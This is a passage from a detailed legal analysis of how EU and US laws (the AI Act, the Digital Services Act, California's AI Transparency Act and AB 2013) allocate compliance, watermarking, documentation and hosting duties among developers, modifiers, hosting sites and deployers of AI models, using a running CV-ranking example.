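Schnurr's opt-out could also backfire for an open developer. If A banned all high-risk uses in its licence to avoid making agreements with companies like D, it might lose its exemption under Article 53(2) and have to give them documentation after all.

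Schnurr's practical objection still matters, because A cannot make an agreement with a company it does not know exists. To solve this, the duty could take effect when D contacts A and explains what it is building. A would not have to search for its users, but it could not refuse D merely because they had no contract. This would fit the wording better than Schnurr's condition, though a popular developer might receive hundreds of such requests and would need the limits that Schnurr proposes.

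### An agent that calls outside services

These rules are harder to apply to AI agents, which are systems that plan their own steps and use outside tools to carry them out. Suppose D turns its tool into an agent. For each applicant, the agent looks up former employers with a free search engine, has a paid service translate foreign certificates, and uses a second company's model to check the ranking.

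D is still the provider, since it designed the agent for recruitment. If it added these abilities to a tool already on the market, it would probably need a new conformity assessment. According to Schnurr, one example of a change that may affect compliance is adding functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously.

D has contracts with the translation service and the second model's supplier, so it can negotiate agreements with them. Read literally, Article 25(4) also covers the search engine and the websites it finds, because it applies to any service used in a high-risk system and free websites are not usually open-source. But the agent may discover a site while it is assessing an applicant, and the site's owner will not know, so a written agreement is impossible in practice. Schnurr leaves open whether such services are exempt.

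Schnurr's direct-contract condition excludes the owner of a small website, whom it would be absurd to expect to support D's compliance. But it also excludes A, whose model affects every ranking. A better test might be how much the supplier's product affects the system's risks, which Schnurr uses only to limit what D may ask for. That test would include A and exclude the website owner, but it would be harder to apply, because A and D could disagree about how much A's model affects the risks, whereas anyone can check whether a contract exists.

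Outside services can also change the agent's behaviour without anybody modifying the agent. If the search engine started to show negative news stories first, some applicants might drop in the rankings. D would have to notice this through its monitoring. D's logs could show the agent's queries and the results it received, but not why the search engine had chosen those results.

Article 25 is even harder to apply to a general agent that takes up recruitment on its own. Suppose an employer asks a general office agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent decides to rank the applicants. The new-purpose rule applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, and Schnurr considers it poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour. If the vendor had not consistently excluded recruitment, it would probably be the provider of a high-risk system under the draft guidelines.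 If the vendor had consistently excluded it, the most sensible answer may be that the employer changed the system's purpose by giving the agent the task, and so became the provider. That would be harsh on an employer who did not expect a ranking, but otherwise the high-risk system might have no provider.

D can design the system to avoid some of these problems. It could restrict the agent to an approved list of services, sign agreements with the most important ones and save a copy of every result the agent uses. It could also test how the rankings change when a service fails or returns false information. These measures would make the agent less flexible, but without them D might be unable to explain why an applicant was rejected if the decision relied on a web page that no longer exists.

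## What EU law requires of sites that host models

D found C's file on a public site that also stores A's original model and B's version. The site is the only party that deals with all three uploaders, but it has no duties under the AI Act if it only stores their models. It may have duties if it does more, such as running the models for customers. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers what the site must do about illegal uploads.

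*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes sites that host AI models as "a new form of user-generated content platform". The best known is Hugging Face, which began in New York in 2016 as a start-up that tried to build chatbots. It now has more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the chip company's announcement of its plan to buy the site.

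### Why storing a model creates no role under the AI Act

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission regards the developer that uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as the provider. It treats the first public upload as placing the model on the market, so the developer's duties begin then, and the site does not share them. The guidelines cover only the AI Act and do not settle whether the site is liable under other laws.

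A hosting company is still the provider of any general-purpose model that it develops and releases itself, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3. When several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. A hosting company that coordinated volunteers in building a model might therefore be its provider.

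The closest role for a site that hosts other people's models is distributor, but the Act applies that role only to AI systems. Its definition of a provider mentions both systems and general-purpose models, so it is hard to dismiss the difference as careless drafting. A site that stores only other people's models is not an "operator" either, because that term covers only providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors.

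The difference between a model and a system can be small on a hosting site. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The settings files that usually accompany the weights do not provide an interface, but a box on the model's page where visitors can type a question does. If the site adds such a box to A's page, somebody could argue that the site is offering a system.

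### Services that can give a site a role

The table shows how a site's likely role changes with the services it offers. The Commission has not issued specific guidance on most of these cases.

| What the site does | Likely role | Main consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stores other people's models | None | No duties |
| Hosts applications that others have built | Possibly distributor | Checks on high-risk applications |
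| Runs models and sells access to them | Probably provider of an AI system | Marking of AI-generated output |
| Fine-tunes models for customers | Possibly downstream modifier | Usually no duties, because the changes are too small |
| Sells another company's high-risk system under its own name | Provider of that system | All of a high-risk provider's duties, unless a contract allocates them differently |
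| Releases its own general-purpose model | Provider of the model | The same duties as A |

**Hosting applications.** Suppose D uploads a working version of its CV-ranking tool that employers can use on the site. The site then makes an AI system available, so it fits the wording of the distributor definition if it acts commercially. Under Article 24 of the EU AI Act, which applies to recruitment tools from December 2027, a distributor must check that a high-risk system has the CE mark, a copy of the declaration of conformity and instructions for use. It must also check that the provider has given its name and contact details and has a quality management system. The site could check most of this from D's page, but it would probably have to rely on D's claim to have a quality management system.

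If the site has reason to believe that the tool does not meet the requirements, it must not offer the tool until D has fixed it. If the tool is already on the site, the site must correct it, withdraw it or make sure that D does so. If the tool also presents a risk, the site must immediately inform D and the authorities.

These duties suit a shop with a limited range of products. If Hugging Face took ten minutes to check whether each of its million applications was high-risk, it would need about 167,000 hours, or a year's work by roughly 100 people. There are also legal reasons to doubt that a site is the distributor of everything its users upload. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 puts online marketplaces in a separate category from distributors, with different duties. The AI Act has no such category, but its Article 2(5), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, says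 the Act does not affect the Digital Services Act's rules on the liability of intermediaries. The chapter of the Digital Services Act that contains those rules also forbids a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store.

A sensible compromise would be to treat a site as the distributor of an application only if the site selects, promotes or sells that application, for instance by taking a share of D's subscription fees. The site would then have to check far fewer applications, and would already know something about each of them.

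The German cloud company IONOS runs open models in its own data centres and sells access to them. On its *European Union AI Act* page, IONOS names the developers as the providers of the models and itself as the provider of an AI system, because it offers the models under its own name and through its own programming interface. It takes this position on every model in its catalogue, including those it has not modified. Its customers are deployers, or providers if they build their own systems.

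Another cloud company could dispute this reading. The European Commission lists programming interfaces and cloud services among the ways of placing a *model* on the market, so selling access through them need not turn the model into a system. A company that only ran A's model might then have no role. But IONOS's reading is more credible than one that would free it from duties, because it had little to gain by declaring itself a provider.

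The most immediate duty is in Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. IONOS set 1 December as the date for adding an invisible statistical watermark to text, and a watermark and a signed credential to images. Customers cannot turn the marking off, and the output may differ slightly from that of the same model elsewhere. If D rented A's model from IONOS, it would therefore have to test the rented version rather than rely entirely on tests of a downloaded copy.

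IONOS's choice of role could also oblige it to help D. If D turned IONOS's general system into a recruitment tool, Article 25(2) would require IONOS to cooperate with D unless IONOS had clearly ruled out such uses. IONOS's page does not rule them out, and it describes how the service can support customers with high-risk applications, giving employment as an example. Under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, a regulator might ask whether high-risk uses are part of the service's intended purpose. If they were, IONOS would have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

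IONOS would give D links to A's model card and licence, but no assurance that A's documentation was complete, because IONOS does not verify it. When IONOS compresses a model itself, it identifies the original and publishes its own test results. The law probably does not require C to do either.

**Cloud catalogues.** Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry offer the companies' own models alongside other developers'. Amazon is the provider of its own models and probably of the systems through which it offers them. If IONOS's reading is right, Amazon is at most the provider of the system when it offers other developers' models. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the system's provider, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities supervise most other systems. Customers who complain about two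 models in the same catalogue may therefore need to contact different authorities.

**Fine-tuning.** If a site fine-tunes A's model for a customer, control of the weights again helps to decide whether the site or the customer is the modifier. This rarely matters, because most such jobs are far below the one-third threshold.

A site that put its own name on D's tool would become the tool's provider under the rebranding rule in Article 25. That rule does not cover models, and a site that put its own name on A's model would not fit the general definition of a provider either, because it neither developed the model nor had somebody develop it. Customers might then believe that the site was responsible for a model it knew very little about.

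### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065) applies to hosts of any kind of user content, including models. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content stored at a user's request if the host does not know about the content and promptly removes or blocks it after finding out. For damages claims, the host can also lose this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

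The protection covers what users upload. It does not free a site from its own duties under the AI Act, and separate rules decide when a platform is liable for a defective product. The protection may also not cover what a model generates on the site's computers. If a customer's prompt makes A's model produce a defamatory text, neither A nor the customer has uploaded that text, so the site would struggle to argue that it was only storing user content.

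Every host, however small, must let people report illegal content electronically. A report should explain why the content is illegal and where it is. It counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that removes or restricts content must generally give the uploader its reasons. Platforms must also have a complaints procedure, unless the company running them has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

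Platforms on which consumers can make contracts with traders must also collect each trader's name, address, telephone number, email address, proof of identity, payment details and any entry in a trade register. They must make best efforts to check this information and must show buyers part of it. Companies below the same size limit are exempt.

This duty would apply to a site that lets businesses sell models to consumers, if the site is large enough. It probably doesn't apply to a site that offers only free downloads, although accepting a free licence is arguably also a contract. If it did apply, D could find out who A and B are, but not who C is, because a volunteer who isn't acting commercially is not a trader.

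The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties, such as yearly assessments of risks to society, apply only to platforms that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face is probably well below this threshold, since it has 18 million users worldwide, although the Act also counts visitors without an account. Neither this Act nor the AI Act includes a duty specifically for sites that host models, but California has passed one.

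### Whether a model can be illegal content

The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A file of weights is information, so a model can be illegal content if it breaks another law.

The model might contain illegal material. Gorwa and Veale point out that generative models can memorise parts of their training data or reconstruct them closely. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies under copyright law, in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation. If other courts applied this to open models, A's file could be an infringing copy of the lyrics in it. A rightsholder would still have to convince the site, for example by supplying prompts that reliably reproduce the lyrics.

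A system can also be illegal because of what it generates. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned placing AI systems on the market if they are intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably generate such material without significant technical changes. An application that advertises undressing people in photographs would clearly be illegal content, and a site that received a report about it could hardly claim to need a detailed legal examination to recognise this.

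However, the ban applies only to systems, so an image model fine-tuned for the same purpose falls outside its wording until somebody adds an interface. This gap is unfortunate because adding an interface takes little skill, though distributing the model alone might break national criminal law. A site that runs the model for visitors under its own name may be the provider of a banned system, and the Digital Services Act would not protect it.

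Missing documentation is the hardest case. The recitals of the Digital Services Act give the sale of non-compliant products as an example of illegal content. By analogy, a general-purpose model that A released in 2026 without a training summary might be illegal content. But a site that received a report about the missing summary would have to find out whether the model was general-purpose, whether the research exclusion applied, and whether A had released it before August 2025 and so still had time to publish one. For a well-known language model with a clear release date, the answers could be fairly obvious. A court might still hesitate to make the site remove a useful model because of a missing document. Asking A to add the summary first seems more proportionate.

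### Whether checking documents weakens a site's immunity

Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its immunity merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with due care, or takes steps to comply with EU or national law. This partly removes the risk that a site will lose its immunity more easily the more it learns from checking its users' documents.

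But Article 7 does not let a site ignore what it finds. Suppose the site automatically checks whether every model page links to a training summary. A missing link on A's page does not prove that A has broken the law. But if an employee reads B's documentation and finds that B trained the model on stolen personnel files, the site will probably have to act on that knowledge.

The risk also depends on what the site tells its users. A site can easily check whether a label such as "training summary provided by the uploader" is true. A badge saying "AI Act compliant" is the site's own claim, and immunity for user content would not protect the site if the badge were wrong. IONOS avoids this problem by linking to the developers' documents without vouching for them, but D still has to find out for itself whether the documents are any good.

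A site can therefore help a good deal at fairly low legal risk by recording which documents exist, who supplied them and which version of the model they describe. It takes on more risk when it judges whether the documents are true or sufficient.

### How sites have moderated models

In practice, sites have acted mainly under their own rules. Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai in 2023 and 2024. Their first example is GPT-4chan, which the Swiss researcher Yannic Kilcher made in 2022. He trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for hateful posts. Kilcher used the model to run a bot that posted there more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

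Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the model might stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. The company had no content policy that covered such a case. Its staff eventually blocked all access to the model, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Hugging Face could not handle the case so informally today. The Digital Services Act requires a site to explain in its terms what it restricts, apply those terms fairly and give an uploader like Kilcher its reasons for a restriction. Delangue's first proposal would also matter more under the AI Act, because without the demonstration Hugging Face would only have been storing the model and would have had no role under the Act.

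Hugging Face promoted licences that restrict how people may use a model. GitHub, the software-sharing site that Microsoft bought in 2018, already had rules for hacking tools, which both security researchers and criminals can use, before it had to deal with software for making deepfakes. Civitai, which specialises in image-generation models, struggled with copyright infringement and with sexual images of real people made without their consent. In May 2025 it announced that it would ban models and images depicting real people.

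Gorwa and Veale think some of the sites' methods, such as moderation through licences, may be unsustainable. The AI Act has since added another risk, because a developer that follows a site's advice and restricts many uses in its licence may lose the open-source exemption, which allows only proportionate restrictions on seriously risky uses.

They also concluded that model marketplaces operated in a kind of "regulatory vacuum" between the laws on platforms and those on AI. This was somewhat overstated even in 2024, because the Digital Services Act already applied to hosts of any user content. Since then, the Commission has clarified that the developer who uploads a model is its provider, and lawmakers have banned some of the systems that caused the worst problems. But the criticism still holds for documentation, because the AI Act does not require a site that only stores models to ask A,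 B or C for it.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, as Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports. By late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The purchase was still pending in early December.

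Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models there. Nvidia would therefore control a site where its models compete with other companies' for attention, and could influence which ones visitors see first.

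After the purchase, Nvidia would still be the provider of the general-purpose models it had released, and A would still be the provider of its own. But Nvidia and Hugging Face would be part of the same group, so if Hugging Face offered a system based on one of Nvidia's general-purpose models, the AI Office would generally supervise that system. A national authority would usually remain responsible for a similar system based on A's model.

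## Rules outside the EU on modifying, licensing and hosting models

From 1 January 2027, California will restrict which AI models a site may offer for download. The rule is part of the California AI Transparency Act, which requires hidden marks in the images, video and audio that generative systems produce. The Act also regulates people who modify a system or license it to others. It covers systems publicly accessible in California, so it could apply to A, B and C in Europe if Californians can download their files.

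However, the marking rules do not cover text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes. The model in the example chain generates only text, so suppose instead that A trained an image generator, B fine-tuned it on product photographs, C compressed B's version, and D built C's file into a design app.

### Who must mark AI-generated media in California

California's lawmakers passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942. In 2025 they passed AB 853, which delayed the start to 2 August 2026 and added the rule for hosting sites. The marking duties originally applied only to producers of systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to the text of both laws in the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024). A third law, SB 1000, removed that limit with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, about eight weeks after the start date,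 according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

The table compares the two versions, using the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

| Subject | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Producers of generative systems with over a million monthly visitors or users | Producers of any publicly accessible generative system |
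| Visible label | Producer must offer it as an option | No duty |
| Hidden mark | Required, with feasibility limits on some details | Required as far as technically feasible |
| Free tool for checking marks | Producer must provide one | Producer may direct users to someone else's |
| Licensee removes the marks | Producer must revoke the licence within 96 hours | Producer must end the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |

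The hidden mark must give the producer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must follow widely recognised industry standards. Cropping, resizing and similar minor edits do not require a mark. SB 1000 also ends earlier lawsuits over conduct that is no longer illegal, such as failing to offer visible labels in August.

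Lawmakers dropped the visible label partly because it was easy to fake, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The bill's author also worried that viewers would assume unlabelled images were real. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had sponsored AB 853, objected that visible labels are the easiest way to find out where an image came from, and pointed out that Washington's legislature had adopted a similar law that kept them.

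Hidden marks have some of the same weaknesses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) warns that a screenshot or file compression can remove a watermark, and that someone can add a false watermark to a real photograph by running it through an image generator.

The most important change for the example chain is the end of the million-user limit. The Senate committee explained that lawmakers wanted the duties to cover people who download and modify open-source systems. B therefore has to mark images, and C probably does too. Unlike in the EU, C's status does not depend on whether C acts commercially. The penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts separately, so C could owe $150,000 for 30 days of violations.

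C would also find it hard to comply. Weights can produce an image, but the software that runs them usually attaches the record of the image's origin. C could publish software that does this by default, but any user could turn it off. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post from August 2026, describes two possible outcomes: the words "technically feasible" exempt open models from the duty entirely, or nobody may lawfully publish them in California.

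It seems more likely that C must include whatever marking is feasible but does not have to make it impossible to remove. This reading fits the final text, which applies the feasibility condition to the whole marking duty. It is unclear how much work would count as feasible for a volunteer. Even using somebody else's checking tool would be hard for C, because users must be able to reach the tool through the system's user interface, and a bare weights file has no interface.

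### What happens when a licensee removes the marks

Under the original Act, A's contracts had to require licensees to keep the marking function, and A had to revoke the licence of any licensee it knew had removed it. This was a problem for open-source developers, because standard licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable. TechNet, a technology industry group, also complained that a draft of SB 1000 made model developers police their customers.

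The final version of SB 1000 works differently:

1. When A licenses its system, it must notify the licensee of the licensee's duties under the Act.
2. If A knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, A has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice must fix the system or stop using and distributing it, and must report to A within 96 hours.
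4. If A receives no report, or learns from the report that the licensee has done neither, A must inform California's Attorney General.

A can therefore keep its Apache licence and send B a notice. The licence still permits B to distribute the system, but the Act forbids B to do so until it restores the marks. A does not have to monitor its licensees.

A developer who publishes weights under a permissive licence probably has licensees in the relevant sense, because a permissive licence is still a licence, although The Build argued otherwise. Under Apache 2.0, people who download the weights receive rights directly from the developer, even if they got the file from someone else. The practical limit is that the developer must know about the change and be able to identify the person who made it. The Act does not define "identifiable", so it is unclear whether a username on a hosting site is enough.

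### What a hosting site may not knowingly offer

Under AB 853, a hosting platform is a website or application from which Californians can download the source code or weights of a generative system, whether or not they pay. From 1 January 2027, such a platform "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under the marking rules. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

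California's host rule applies to offering models for download, not to running them. This is almost the reverse of the EU's AI Act, under which a site that only stores models has no role but may gain one by running them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes an earlier draft that covered any website that made a system available for use, whether or not the site knew that the marks were missing. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) shows that by September 2025 lawmakers had limited the rule to downloads and added the word "knowingly". A cloud company that only runs A's model is therefore not a hosting platform, though it may have to mark images itself if it counts as producing the system.

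Before SB 1000, it was unclear whether the host rule covered systems from small developers. The rule refers to disclosures "pursuant to" the marking section, which required nothing of developers below the million-user limit, so a host could argue that no required mark was missing. Since SB 1000, the rule has clearly covered small developers' systems. The remaining exceptions are narrow, such as a temporary one for assistive technology for people with disabilities. The words "pursuant to" still matter for language models, because without them the rule might seem to ban hosting any model that generates only text.

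The Act does not define "knowingly". Under California's criminal code, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, whether or not they know the conduct is illegal. The host rule is not yet in force, so no court has applied it. The table shows the likely results if a court used the criminal code's meaning.

| Situation | Does the host know? |
|---|---|
| Staff are aware that some image generators on the site are probably unmarked | Probably not, because they do not know which |
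| C's page states that C removed the marking, but no employee has read it | Open to argument |
| Staff read a report that names C's file and shows how to confirm that its images are unmarked | Probably |
| The site tests C's file and finds no marks | Yes |

If a host that wants to comply asks every uploader whether their system marks its output, some will answer no, and the host will have to block their files. If it avoids asking, a prosecutor may accuse it of deliberate ignorance. EU law gives hosts some protection when they check uploads in good faith, but California's Act has no such clause. The Build expected hosts to respond by using filters, blocking visitors from California or requiring a statement from each uploader. Requiring a statement would do the least harm, as long as the host asked only people who upload image, video or audio generators.

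The penalty for hosts is also unclear. They owe $5,000 per violation like everyone else, but the clause that counts each day as a separate violation does not mention them. A host that knowingly leaves C's file online for a month might owe $5,000 or many times that.

Hosts may also challenge the rule in court. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and overrides inconsistent state laws. In 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes. A host could argue that the weights C uploaded are also user content. California could reply that the rule regulates how a product works rather than what someone has said.

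### Who must mark output in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes the provider of the AI system responsible for marking. In the image example, the provider is D, who sells the design app, not A, B, C or a site that only stores their files. According to a recital quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, developers can build marking into a general-purpose model to help the downstream provider comply. A does not have to do so, and D remains responsible if A's method fails.

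| Question | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Which output needs a hidden or machine-readable mark? | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Must someone who publishes only a fine-tuned model mark its output? | Yes, as far as feasible | Usually not |
| Does a site that offers only downloads have a duty? | Yes, from January 2027, if it knows that marks are missing | No |
| Must anyone add a visible label? | No | Yes, professional users of AI must disclose deepfakes |

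The duty has applied in full since the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. It covers text, so if D's recruitment tool in the original example writes a paragraph explaining each applicant's ranking, D must probably mark that paragraph. A numerical score alone is not synthetic text. D can add a statistical watermark without A's help, because D controls the software that chooses each word from the model's predictions.

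*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) includes a statement from the chairs of the group that drafted the marking part of the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, who describe the California and EU rules as aligned. This may be true of the marks, but the laws make different people responsible for marking. The EU's choice suits finished products, since D controls what its app attaches to an image. California's also covers people who download C's file and run it at home, with no one in D's role.

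### Training data under AB 2013

Another California law, AB 2013, applies to text as well, so it covers the language model in the original chain. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data on their own websites. The summary must include, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number of data points, which may be a general range;
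- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

California's law treats anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use as a developer. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and the definition expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. B must therefore publish a summary if training on its billion tokens materially changed how the model performs, regardless of how much compute it used. In the EU, B probably has no duty to publish anything because it used far less than a third of A's training compute.

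B would have to describe only the data it used itself, much as a significant modifier in the EU documents only its own changes. C might also count as a developer if compression made the model noticeably worse, but it would have little to report. D could have more to report, because the law counts testing and validation as training. If D tested the model on old job applications, it might have to describe those applications.

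For D, B's summary could be the most useful document that either jurisdiction requires from B. It would show whether B had used a recruitment company's records, for example, but not how B's training changed the ranking of foreign names. It would also give less detail about scraped websites than the EU's template requires. D might have to look for the summary on B's website, because the law does not require B to put it on the model's page. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The AI company xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

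### Laws for the largest developers

Several American states also regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 140 times the compute used for A's model. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

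New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It requires safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Terms.Law (2026).

None of these laws imposes duties on B, C, D, E or the hosting site in the example chain. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as focused on development, unlike laws that affect downstream deployment. Later fine-tuning counts towards SB 53's compute threshold, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. SB 53 therefore does not cover a firm that uses a short training run to remove the safeguards from another company's frontier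 model. D could learn something from a large developer's published documents, but they concern disasters such as mass deaths, not bias in recruitment.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI models. Three major proposals were before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could matter to people harmed further down the chain.

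Congress has not passed a statute to stop the states from regulating AI either. The Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws, as Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a pause from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so hosts and developers should still prepare for California's January deadline.

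### China's draft export controls

Many of the open models that companies fine-tune and build on come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

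Suppose A were a Chinese company and had released its model before the rules took effect. The exemption should protect that release, so B, C and D could probably keep using the files they had. The exemption should also cover Moonshot's K3 for the same reason, since its weights came out in July 2026.

A's next model differs from those already published because it will not yet be public when A first uploads it. If the final list covered the technology in the new model, A might need a licence to publish the weights on a foreign site. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so a complete halt seems unlikely, but a refusal or long delay could leave D with an old model and no official fixes. A could still offer the new version through a programming interface, but D would lose the advantages of having its own copy.

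Until the final list applies, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). D would be wise to keep its own copy of A's model and licence, with the date A published them.

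## How regulators and injured people can hold each party to account

A regulator can order a developer or product maker to follow the AI Act and can fine it for a breach, but the fine goes to public funds, not to the people harmed. Anyone who wants compensation must bring their own claim, often under the EU's Product Liability Directive. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but not the discrimination that D's CV tool might cause.

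### What the Commission can do to a model developer

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026) also lists the power to withdraw a model from the EU market.

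*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission's evaluations and proceedings work. The Commission may ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A's weights are already public, so the Commission could test the model without A's help and would need A mainly for its training records.

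Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, such as a risk of serious damage to health, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model.

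The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If A had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, more than seven times its turnover. Article 101 sets no reduced maximum for small companies, whereas the article on fines for system providers limits a small company's fine to the lower of the two figures. With the same turnover, D would risk at most €60,000 for most breaches. The difference in actual fines should be smaller, because the Commission must keep its fines proportionate and consider the gravity and duration of the breach.

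Withdrawal would work poorly against an open model. A could delete its own upload, but B's and C's versions would stay online and D would still have its copy. Someone would have to ask the hosting site to remove B's and C's versions as illegal content, and the site might dispute that they are illegal.

### Who supervises the other parties

National authorities supervise most AI systems, including D's tool and E's use of it. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone has supervised most systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act.

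Under the European Union's amending regulation, national authorities still supervise some systems built on a provider's own model, such as systems used in medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts. Recruitment is not among these exceptions, so if A sold a CV-ranking tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise D's almost identical tool.

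| Party | Supervisor under the AI Act | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI Office | No training summary |
| B and C | None, unless they become providers | – |
| D | National authority | No checks for bias (from December 2027) |
| E | National authority | Ignoring D's instructions (from December 2027) |
| Hosting site | None while it only stores models | – |

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. It can also impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

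The Omnibus also allows fines for companies that do not give a high-risk provider the help that Article 25 requires. The fines cover both the duties of a system's first provider and the written agreements with suppliers. The rule applies to "providers and operators". A is a provider, so from December 2027 it could be fined for refusing to make an agreement with D. The wording does not clearly cover C, or a supplier that sells only software tools. It does cover D, which would be harsh if D had asked A for an agreement and never received an answer.

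Another amendment could help rejected applicants indirectly. Under it, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation kept under the AI Act from the national authority that supervises the system, and the authority must request it from D or E if necessary. An equality body could therefore read the results of D's bias tests, which an applicant has no right to see. But it could not obtain a record of B's fine-tuning, because B never made one.

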